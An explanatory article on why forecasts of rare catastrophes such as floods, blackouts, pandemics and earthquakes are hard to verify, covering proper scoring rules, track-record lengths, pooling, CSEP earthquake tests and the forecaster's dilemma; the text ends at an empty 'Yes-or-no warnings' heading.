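# Forecasts of Rare Catastrophes: Why They Are Hard to Check, and How to Choose What to Measure

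## What is a forecast of a rare catastrophe, and how are forecasts normally checked?

A rare catastrophe is an event that does very great harm and has happened seldom or never in the available record. Examples include a pandemic that infects half a country and the collapse of a national power grid. Governments, insurers and engineers estimate the chances of such events to decide how much to spend on preparation, but these estimates are much harder to check than to make.

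A forecast might give a town a 1% chance of a disastrous flood in any one year. Forecasts like this are common. The "100-year flood" in news reports is a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, according to *100 year flood* by the United States Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that measures the country's rivers. If a year passes and the river stays within its banks, what does that show about the forecast?

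A year without a flood is very weak evidence about whether a forecast of a 1% chance was right. That forecast gave a year without a flood a 99% chance, but a forecast of 0.1% would have given it 99.9% and a forecast of 10% would have given it 90%, so such a year is likely under all three. It favours the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99, a difference of less than one part in a hundred. A flood would not have refuted the 1% forecast either, since things with a 1% chance do happen. Waiting longer helps less than one might hope. According to the USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a house exposed to a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. So even if the forecast is exactly right, the odds are nearly three to one that the owner will pay off the mortgage without seeing a flood.

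### What a forecast has to contain

A probability forecast is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. In an American forecast, for example, a 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a particular point over a certain period, according to the National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* Without the amount, the place or the period, people can disagree about whether it rained. A warning that a town may flood badly some day cannot be scored, because it gives no probability, no date and no definition of a bad flood.

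Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. For example, the USGS uses observed data to estimate flood probabilities, including the 0.1% chance each year of a "1,000-year flood". American rivers don't have close to a thousand years of gauge readings, so hydrologists get that figure by extending a curve fitted to the floods on record. Even the size of a flood with a 1% chance each year is uncertain. On the Big Piney River, the USGS is 90% sure that such a flood would crest between 20.6 and 22.85 feet, which corresponds to a flow of between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second. Floods are a favourable case, because people have measured them for a long time.

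Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as predicted. For example, events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. In NPR's *Confusion With a Chance of Clarity* (2014), the meteorologist Jason Samenow explained that a 20% forecast means measurable rain in two of every ten similar weather situations. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. A single outcome cannot show that a single forecast was badly calibrated, unless that forecast was 0% or 100%.

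A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and not much use. In a town where rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be right about the frequency but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Forecasters therefore want a measure that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones.

### How scoring works

That measure is a score, a penalty computed from the stated chance and the outcome, so lower is better. The best-known is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated chance and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the chance the forecaster gave to what happened.

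The Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome because the plain distance would reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%. If the penalty is the plain distance, forecasting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.42 (0.7 on the three days in ten when it rains, 0.3 on the other seven). Forecasting 0% gives an average of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain that it will stay dry. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the false 0%, so the forecaster does better by being honest.

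This holds for any belief. For a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they state their true belief. The logarithmic score is also proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. When two forecasters are scored on the same events, the one with the lower average score is preferred.

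The averaging matters a great deal. Here is how four forecasters of the town's flood would score on a single year.

| Stated chance of flood | Brier score, quiet year | Brier score, flood year | Logarithmic score, quiet year | Logarithmic score, flood year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

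In a year without a flood, the forecaster who called a flood impossible gets a perfect score under both rules and ranks first. No choice of proper rule prevents this, because propriety concerns expected scores, not the score from a single year. In a year with a flood, the two rules give different results. The Brier score barely separates a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast, even though the first is ten times higher. The logarithmic score separates them clearly and gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule matters. There is a good case for using the logarithmic score for rare events, because the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand is often the main question.

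### Why it works for rain

These methods were developed on rain forecasts, which suit them almost perfectly. The National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that human forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

When there are enough data, forecasters can check a probability forecast by gathering every case in which they gave a 90% chance, counting how often the event happened, and doing the same for 80%, 70% and so on. In *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, Hamill (2026) built a small neural network that turns hourly chances of rain into chances for six-hour periods, and tested it this way across the contiguous United States on 228 days of 2025, with four rounds of forecasts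 a day. For light rain (at least 0.25 mm) forecast 12 hours ahead, the network's 90% forecasts came true about 90% of the time.

Hamill ran the same check on a cruder method, which treated each hour's rain as independent of the hour before. Because wet hours actually tend to follow wet hours, this method's 90% forecasts came true only about 77% of the time. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking likelier cases above less likely ones, so only a comparison with observed frequencies could reveal the error in the cruder method's probabilities.

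Several things made that comparison possible. There were millions of cases at most levels of probability, though they were not all independent, since one storm wets thousands of neighbouring points together. Hamill allowed for this by treating whole days as the unit when calculating margins of error, and for light rain the margins were still only about two percentage points at most. The outcomes were known within three days. Conditions were also stable enough for forecasts of one stretch of weather to draw on data from another. The network was trained on the first nine days of each month and tested on days from the twelfth onwards, which makes sense only if late March behaves much like early March. Finally, forecasting rain does not change the chance that it will fall.

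Even for rain, the number of cases falls quickly towards the extremes. For heavier falls (at least 10 mm in six hours) forecast two days ahead, Hamill had about 2 million cases at a stated chance of 30%, about 59,000 at 90%, and 276 at 100%. Rain came in all 276. The standard method for computing a margin of error reshuffles the observed outcomes, so with no failures to reshuffle, it gave a margin of zero. That zero doesn't show that rain is certain whenever the stated chance is 100%. A record with only one kind of outcome can look flawless under the usual methods because it holds so little information, and most catastrophes have only this kind of record.

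### What a rare catastrophe lacks

Some official forecasts of catastrophes include numbers. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, explains that each risk is placed in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. A future pandemic, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill, is in the 5–25% band over a five-year period.

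The pandemic entry lacks the many cases and quick outcomes that make rain forecasts easy to check. Britain gets only one five-year window at a time, and the government replaced its 2023 register with newer editions before five years were up, so the forecast changed before anyone could check the old one. If no pandemic comes by 2031, that will fit a true chance of 5% and, only slightly less well, a true chance of 25%. Telling such numbers apart would take a discouragingly large number of years without a pandemic.

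Conditions are not stable either. The register assesses malicious threats such as cyber attacks over two years instead of five, on the grounds that these threats change much faster. Publishing a forecast can also change the odds, since a government that takes a warning seriously will spend money to prevent the disaster. If the disaster then doesn't happen, the forecast may have been too high, or the government's response may have prevented it.

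Sometimes there are no domestic events from which to estimate a base rate. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2023 register gave the failure of the national electricity transmission system a 1–5% chance, while noting that Great Britain "has never experienced a nationwide loss of power". The domestic base rate is therefore zero, which nobody believes is the right forecast. The compilers instead used foreign examples: a 2019 blackout across Argentina and Uruguay and, for the 2026 edition, the voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025. This is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend on a judgement about how closely the British grid resembles those abroad, and we won't be able to test that judgement by scoring forecasts any time soon.

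Pooling the register's 95 risks would provide more cases to check. One could then test whether risks in the 5–25% band occur between one time in twenty and one time in four. This would be worth doing, but the more frequent risks, such as cold spells, would supply most of the outcomes, and accurate forecasts of those are weak evidence that the pandemic forecasts are accurate. The risks are also linked, since the compilers expect a national blackout to knock out water and communications in a "domino effect".

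### The drunk and the lamp-post

An analyst who cannot check the forecast that matters can still measure many other things, and may choose them because they are easy to measure. The analyst is then like the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he lost them down the road.

O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a series of posts to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the joke as far back as the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man who has dropped a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square. Neither this version nor one from 1932 in *Boys' Life* includes a drunk. O'Toole also found a joke dictionary of 1945 that has both the drunk and the lamp-post, but the missing object is a quarter. In a related story, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Middle Eastern folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and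 searches the courtyard because there is more light outside. This story may be the ancestor of the others, as people often assume, but its age is unknown, because the text that O'Toole quotes comes from a collection of 1989 and stories about Nasreddin have kept changing over the centuries.

In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticise research. He called the problem "the principle of the drunkard's search" and complained that it spoiled much of the effort in behavioural science. It is now usually called the streetlight effect or the lamp-post effect, and it means studying what is easy to observe instead of what matters most. Noam Chomsky has told the same joke in defence of science, arguing that science can only look where there is light. He has a point, because starting under the lamp is reasonable if the keys might be there or if the dark part of the street can't be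 searched. The mistake is to forget where the keys fell, and only empirical evidence can show how often researchers make it.

Local power cuts are frequent and brief, so an analyst can forecast them, score the forecasts and improve. The same analyst may work a whole career without being able to score a forecast of a national blackout. When people cannot check their forecasts of a rare catastrophe, they have an incentive to measure something else, which can gradually replace the question they began with.

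## How long a track record would it take to check a very small probability?

An analyst's career lasts perhaps forty years, which is far too short to check a forecast of a very rare event. Suppose a town has no record of a disastrous flood and wants to show that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000 a year. How many years without such a flood would it need?

### The rule of three

If the chance of a flood is *p* every year, and one year's outcome has no bearing on the next, then the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it gives less than a 5% chance to a record as quiet as the real one. The largest value that escapes rejection is the solution of

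(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This formula, called the rule of three, gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the chance per trial after *n* independent trials without an event. Fifty years without an event therefore lower the bound only to about 6% a year. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years, so the town's records would have to go back to about 1000 BC, with no change since then in the climate or the river.

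Even 3,000 years might not be enough, because the town could still flood in that time. If the true probability is 1 in 2,000 a year, well below the target, the town has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 years without a flood. A single flood would lengthen the record it needs to about 4,700 years.

### Telling two forecasters apart

It should be easier to choose between two forecasts than to prove that a risk is below some limit. Suppose that Forecaster A puts the chance of a disastrous flood at 1% a year and Forecaster B puts it at 0.1%. The way to compare them is to work out how likely the town's record would be if each were right, and take the ratio. A quiet year favours B by 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. A flood favours A by 0.01 to 0.001, or 10 to 1. For *n* years with *k* floods, the odds in favour of A are

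10ᵏ × (0.99/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

| Record | Chance of it if A is right | Chance of it if B is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 quiet years | 61% | 95% | 1.6 to 1 for B |
| 50 years with one flood | 31% | 4.8% | 6.4 to 1 for A |
| 254 quiet years | 7.8% | 78% | 10 to 1 for B |
| 331 quiet years | 3.6% | 72% | 20 to 1 for B |

Fifty quiet years are hardly worth having, and it takes 254 of them to cancel one flood.

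How long should the town expect to wait for evidence of 20 to 1, which would make someone who started out undecided about 95% sure? The odds from separate years multiply, so their logarithms add, and one can average the logarithm over what might happen in a year. A flood adds ln 10 = 2.303 in favour of A, and a quiet year adds 0.00905 in favour of B. The average gain for the forecaster who is right is therefore

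- if A is right: 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407 a year
- if B is right: 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674 a year

Dividing the target, ln 20 (about 2.996), by these rates gives roughly 210 years if A is right and 445 years if B is. The average gain is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) uses it to measure how much a forecasting model loses by departing from the true probabilities.

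These waiting times are averages, and the evidence in any one record can be quite different. If A is right, there is a 12% chance of no floods in the first 213 years, and the evidence would then favour B by nearly 7 to 1. There is also only a 36% chance, if A is right, of at least three floods in that time, which is the minimum needed for the evidence to favour A by more than 20 to 1.

### What the scores do with small probabilities

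Scoring the forecasts doesn't solve this problem. Even in a disaster year, A and B get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998 in the earlier table).

The Brier score behaves this way because it depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is always small when both are small. Whichever forecaster is right, the other's expected score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 a year. If the forecasts were 0.1% and 0.01%, still a tenfold disagreement, this gap would shrink a hundredfold. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio, so its expected gap would shrink only about tenfold. The expected gap in logarithmic score is also the average gain in evidence calculated above, because the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the odds between them.

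*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) works through a case with a true chance of 0.1%, chosen because seismologists had estimated a similar chance of a damaging earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. In this case, a forecast of exactly zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%. But a town deciding whether to draw up an evacuation plan would be better served by a forecast of 0.3%, which slightly exaggerates the risk, than by a forecast of zero, which gives it no reason to plan. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty.

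The drawback of the logarithmic score is its volatility, because its penalties have no upper limit. Suppose a third forecaster says one in a million. If a flood comes, this forecaster's penalty exceeds B's by 6.9, and making up that difference at 0.001 a year takes about 6,900 years without a flood. A single event, or a single mistake in recording one, can therefore decide the comparison. Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can have an undue influence on comparisons of this kind.

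Forecasters who get their probabilities from simulations face a related problem. If more earthquakes happen than in any simulated run, the simulations imply a probability of zero, and the forecasters have to choose another value. *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) reports a test that replayed the years 2000 to 2023 month by month, with 100,000 simulations for each forecast. The ranking of the models depended on the method used to fill in the extreme end of the distribution. The most reliable method was to extend the distribution with a power law, under which the probability falls slowly as the count gets very large.

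Choosing a better score also can't add information. When a forecaster gives the same probability every year, both scores depend only on the number of floods and the number of years. The Brier score puts A ahead if floods come more often than once in about 180 years, while the logarithmic score does so if they come more often than once in about 255 years. If the true rate is once in 220 years, the two scores will rank the forecasters differently even over a very long record, which is an example of Waghmare and Ziegel's point about ranking imperfect forecasters.

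That possibility also means that the waiting times of 210 and 445 years are too short, since they assume that either A or B is exactly right. Serafini and colleagues use a stricter test of which forecast is closer to the true chance, even if neither is exactly right. They compute a 95% confidence interval for the true chance and choose a forecast only if the whole interval lies on one side of the line. By that test, the town would need about 670 quiet years to choose B under the Brier score and about 940 under the logarithmic score.

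### Why always saying "no" looks so good

Many people judge forecasters more simply, by how often they are right. For rare events, this measure is worse than either score. *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* (Stephenson, Casati and Wilson, 2004) retells the classic example, a set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley made in the United States in 1884. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 of his 2,803 forecasts and was right in 28 of them. He predicted no tornado in the other 2,703 and was wrong in 23. Overall, he was right 96.6% of the time. In the same year a critic, Gilbert, pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

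Finley's forecasts were still much more useful than always forecasting no tornado. A tornado came after 28% of his warnings and after less than 1% of his all-clears, so a warning from him was a good reason to take shelter. The proportion of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this, because nearly all the correct forecasts are for days when nothing happens. Stephenson and colleagues show that this proportion approaches 100% as events become rarer, whether or not the forecaster has any skill. Several other scores that meteorologists use fall towards zero as events become rarer, for good and bad forecasters alike.

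An official in the town who says "no flood" every year has a 95% chance of a perfect fifty-year record if B is right, and a 61% chance even if A is right. The usual remedy is to measure how much a forecaster improves on stating the base rate. This doesn't help in a town with no floods on record, because the base rate is zero and the official's forecast would become the standard for judging everyone else's.

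### Pooling

The main remedy is to pool records from many towns. A hundred similar towns that flood independently provide 3,000 town-years of data in thirty years. They should provide enough evidence to favor A or B by 20 to 1 in two to five years, instead of the two to five centuries needed with one town. Nuclear engineers pool data from many reactors in the same way when they count accidents per reactor-year.

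Pooling can also combine different kinds of event. If a forecaster lists a hundred unrelated dangers and gives each a 0.1% chance a year, about three of them should happen in thirty years. If none does, the forecaster's probabilities were probably too high, and if ten do, they were probably much too low.

Pooling works only if the events are close to independent, conditions stay much the same while the record builds up, and the cases have similar probabilities. A hundred towns on one river may all flood in the same week, and they then provide little more evidence than one town. Or suppose ten of the hundred towns have a 10% chance of flooding each year and the other ninety have none. The average is 1%, so a long pooled record will match Forecaster A's forecast, even though it is wrong for every town. Pooling different kinds of event, such as the cold spells and pandemics in the UK's risk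 register, makes this problem worse.

### Testing earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have taken pooling further than almost anyone else who forecasts disasters. Large earthquakes are rare in any one place, but small ones are common, and instruments record them all over the world. Since 2007 the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international research community, has used these records to run contests in which all forecasts are filed before the earthquakes happen.

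*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest in California. The organisers divided the state and its surroundings into cells of 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude, and magnitudes into steps of 0.1 from 3.95 upwards. For each day, each model produced an expected number of earthquakes for every cell and magnitude step, using only earthquakes from before that day. Research groups handed over their computer code, and a testing centre ran it without them. The parameters stayed fixed throughout, so no one could adjust a model after it forecast badly. These rules remove most of the ways in which forecasters can make their results look better than they are.

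The most complete results came out in August 2026, in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues). The paper examined 51,625 daily forecasts by 27 models between 2007 and 2018, when there were 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. It concentrated on the 21 models that covered earthquakes of that size. Fifteen of these gave forecasts consistent with where the earthquakes happened, and 20 with how large they were.

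The standard test of the total number of earthquakes assumes that they occur independently, and only two of the 21 models passed it. But earthquakes cluster because one sets off others, and when Bayona and colleagues used a distribution that allows for this, 20 models passed. That distribution is more realistic, but its wider margins also make the test easier, and a model that overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44% still passed. Nine of the models came within 20% of the observed total, which is more impressive. The closest forecast was about 254 earthquakes during the model's time in operation, and there were 246.

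According to Zhuang and Sornette, the best models in CSEP's experiments have almost always been versions of the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of more nearby, on top of a steady background rate. In California, the best of the models that updated daily usually beat a benchmark whose forecasts never changed, though not by a statistically significant margin in the three months of 2012 that included an unusual swarm of earthquakes.

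CSEP launched a similar contest in Italy in 2009, with eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) discusses the trade-off the contest's organisers faced between a short experiment and robust results. Ten years was long enough to be useful. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) found that the models' rankings were stable over time, and that the best models used fault maps and more than a century of past earthquakes. No model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

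Even with thousands of cells, small probabilities are hard to tell apart. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cells, each with a true chance of 0.1%, and compared the correct forecast with one that was three times too low. Their strict test identified the correct forecast only 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score. Otherwise it was almost always inconclusive. They also examined a betting-based score that researchers had used to rank forecasts in some CSEP experiments, and proved that it is generally not proper. When they used it to compare each forecast with a reference forecast that was five times too high, it selected the low forecast a third of the time and the correct one almost never. Most cells stay empty, and in each empty cell a low forecast scores slightly better than a reference that is too high.

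The larger difficulty is that nearly all of the 597 earthquakes were too small to do much harm. Earthquakes generally become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so a period with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more should include about 60 of magnitude 4.95 or more and, on average, less than one of magnitude 6.95 or more. The California record has one that large, at magnitude 7.2. Comparisons are unreliable even well below that size. Bayona and colleagues' *Supplementary material* reports two test periods, with seven and six earthquakes, for the models that forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. The models' measured advantage over the benchmark fluctuated widely at the start of each period.

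The chance of a truly destructive earthquake therefore still comes from extrapolation. The models forecast how many earthquakes there will be and assume that a fixed, tiny fraction of them will be huge. The contest has tested the forecast numbers well but has hardly tested that fraction, at least for earthquakes large enough to destroy cities. Most seismologists accept the extrapolation, and its curve closely fits the smaller earthquakes. But Zhuang and Sornette also discuss a hypothesis, which Sornette helped develop, that some of the greatest earthquakes arise by a different mechanism and don't follow that curve. The evidence so far is suggestive at best. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster could predict small earthquakes perfectly and still be badly wrong about the great ones, and finding that out would require a record of great earthquakes.

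## Why is it a mistake to judge forecasters by the disasters they called?

Great disasters are so rare that when one happens, people tend to judge forecasters by that event alone. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people around L'Aquila, and two years later a group of Italian scientists went on trial for not warning the public. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in November 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had already been reduced to two years.

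In the days before the earthquake, seismologists had put the chance of a damaging one at roughly 0.1%. If that figure was right, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms raised in such conditions would be false. As with the town's flood, one earthquake does not show that the figure was wrong.

After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers made the opposite mistake by celebrating the few economists who had predicted it, under headlines such as "He told us so". Bloomberg later reported when "experts who predicted US economy crisis" expected a recovery. But if a hundred economists had each drawn lots, with a one-in-ten chance of announcing a crash that year, about ten of them would have predicted it by chance.

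In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use both cases to illustrate the dilemma. They write that if people assess forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Skilled forecasters must then choose between stating what they believe and being judged well after a disaster.

Suppose an alarmist gives the town from the previous section a 50% chance of a disastrous flood every year, while Forecaster A gives it 1%. When a flood comes, the alarmist will have given it fifty times the probability that A did. But over fifty years with one flood, the whole record is about seven trillion times more likely under A's forecast than under the alarmist's. A flood is very informative, and between Forecasters A and B it outweighed more than 250 quiet years. But it always favours whoever gave the higher probability, so a judge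 who looks only at floods will pick the most alarmed forecaster, whatever the true risk.

### A perfect forecaster loses

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation of 10,000 cases. In each case, the computer adds a predictable part and an unpredictable part to get the outcome. It draws both from bell curves with a mean of zero, with a variance of 1/3 for the predictable part and 2/3 for the unpredictable part. Outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, count as extreme.

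Three forecasters try to predict the outcome. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and always says zero. The extremist knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. In a second version of the contest, each forecaster states a bell curve instead of a single number, and the logarithmic score measures how well they do. Lower scores are better in both versions.

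| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% | Logarithmic score, all cases | Logarithmic score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but ranks first in the top 5%, even under the logarithmic score, which is normally proper.

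Extreme outcomes are partly luck. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, and in this simulation luck accounts for two-thirds of that. The perfect forecast therefore averages about 0.69 in these cases, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecast averages about 3.19, which is 1.1 too high and so slightly closer. A judge who looks only at extreme cases will blame the perfect forecaster for missing luck that nobody could have foreseen.

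Whether the extremist overtakes the perfect forecaster on extreme cases depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster kept the lead in the top 5% when the unpredictable part was small. With squared errors, an extremist with an exaggeration of 2.5 takes the lead only if luck accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. Smaller exaggerations need less luck to take the lead. Even if luck accounted for only 10%, adding 0.2 to every forecast would improve a forecaster's record on extreme cases and worsen it overall.

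The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model that let its parameters and volatility change over time beat the simplest model's average logarithmic score by 0.83 to 1.04. In the quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the simplest model scored better by 1.63 to 2.02. Judged only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Each of these subsets contains only about ten quarters, so chance may have affected these results.

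Lerch and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar pattern among professional forecasters. In 2010, Denrell and Fang found that the economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the experts who got the most media attention tended to be less accurate.

### Grouping by forecast and grouping by outcome

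Judging forecasts on a subset of cases can be sound. Meteorologists do this when they check the calibration of rain forecasts, and it works because they choose the cases by what they forecast, not by what happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood on 1,000 occasions, and 100 floods follow. The record across all 1,000 forecasts is excellent, because floods came exactly as often as the forecaster said. But it looks terrible to someone who checks only the 100 floods, because the forecaster had called each one unlikely.

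Calibration gives a standard for how often floods should follow a forecast of 10%. There is no such standard for what a good forecaster should have said before a flood, because that depends on how predictable floods are, which is usually unknown. In symbols, one can split the joint distribution of forecasts *F* and outcomes *Y* in two ways:

[*F*, *Y*] = [*F*] [*Y* | *F*] = [*Y*] [*F* | *Y*].

An ideal forecaster's forecast equals the distribution of outcomes that follow it, [*Y* | *F*], and anyone with enough data can check whether it does. But there is no theoretical standard for what the distribution of forecasts before a given outcome, [*F* | *Y*], should be.

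Grouping cases by forecast is a good way to check one forecaster's calibration, but it is a risky way to choose cases for a contest, because the contestants then control which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency deciding whether a costly rainfall system forecasts heavy rain better than a cheap automated one. If the agency counts only the hours when at least one system forecast 20 mm or more, the costly system's staff can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect to win the comparison. If it counts only the hours when the automated system forecast at least 20 mm, that system's developers can avoid the contest by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

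### Giving extreme cases more weight

A natural compromise is to score every case but multiply the scores for extreme outcomes by a larger weight. Unfortunately, this makes a proper scoring rule improper. If the true density of the outcome is *g*(*y*) and the judge multiplies each score by *w*(*y*), forecasters get the best expected score by stating

*f*(*y*) = *w*(*y*) *g*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*) *g*(*z*) d*z*,

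which exaggerates the chance of whatever the judge weights most heavily. If the weight is 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else, the best strategy is to say that a disaster is certain.

The solution is to weight the questions instead of the outcomes. A forecast of a river's height contains answers to many yes-or-no questions, such as whether the river will stay below two metres or below three. One can compute a Brier score for every possible height and add them all up, which gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The threshold-weighted version gives some heights more weight than others:

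twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated chance that the river will peak at *z* or lower, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A town could set *w*(*z*) to 1 above flood level and 0 below. Forecasters would then get a score for their flood forecasts every year, including years without a flood, so a false alarm would worsen their score. This score is proper. In the simulation it restores the right order. The perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, although the unconditional forecaster is close behind the perfect one at 0.019.

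Weighted scores remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they do little to help a judge identify the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the test most likely to identify it at a given rate of false positives uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the whole record. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their ordinary logarithmic scores, so a test based on a weighted score can't do better.

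The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to favour weighted scores. It had 100 observations per test and two imperfect forecasts that differed only for outcomes above zero. When large outcomes were actually fairly common, the weighted scores identified the better forecast less often as the threshold rose. Two of the three also selected the worse forecast more often, even though it made large outcomes too unlikely. When the threshold is so high that none of the 100 observations exceeds it, the forecaster who gave the lowest chance of exceeding it automatically wins, just as a forecaster who calls a flood impossible wins in a year without one.

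### Forecasts that are a single number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as 30 mm of rain, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to score these with an emphasis on extremes. Taggart, who works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, found one. The method splits an ordinary score into parts that each cover one range of values and add up to the original. For the squared error (*x* − *y*)², with forecast *x*, outcome *y* and a boundary at *a*, the part that covers high values is

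- 0 if both *x* and *y* are below *a*
- (*x* − *y*)² if both are at or above *a*
- (*y* − *a*)² if only the outcome reaches *a*
- (*x* − *a*)² + 2(*x* − *a*)(*a* − *y*) if only the forecast reaches *a*.

With a boundary of 20 mm, a forecast of 10 mm followed by 30 mm of rain adds 100 to this part of the score, while a forecast of 30 mm followed by 10 mm adds 300. The larger penalty for false alarms stops forecasters from gaining by always predicting heavy rain. Forecasters who want the best expected score on this part alone can still do no better than to state their honest average.

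Suppose many people use the forecast, and each acts if it exceeds their own threshold. The high part of the score is proportional to how much more people with thresholds above the boundary lose, on average, than they would with a perfect forecast. In one of Taggart's examples, with 10,000 simulated cases, two systems had almost the same mean squared error (4.14 and 4.02). The high parts of their scores were 3.53 and 1.36, so the second system was clearly better for people with high thresholds.

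Taggart's method works for forecasts of averages, quantiles and a few related quantities, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme cases. Taggart applied it to two years of daily rainfall forecasts for Sydney, with the weight starting at 35.8 mm and reaching its full value at 42.2 mm. Daily rainfall there exceeds 35.8 mm about 12 times a year, so the comparison probably depended on about two dozen wet days. Two years of forecasts would usually include no cases of a disaster that happens once in a century.

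### Yes-or-no warnings

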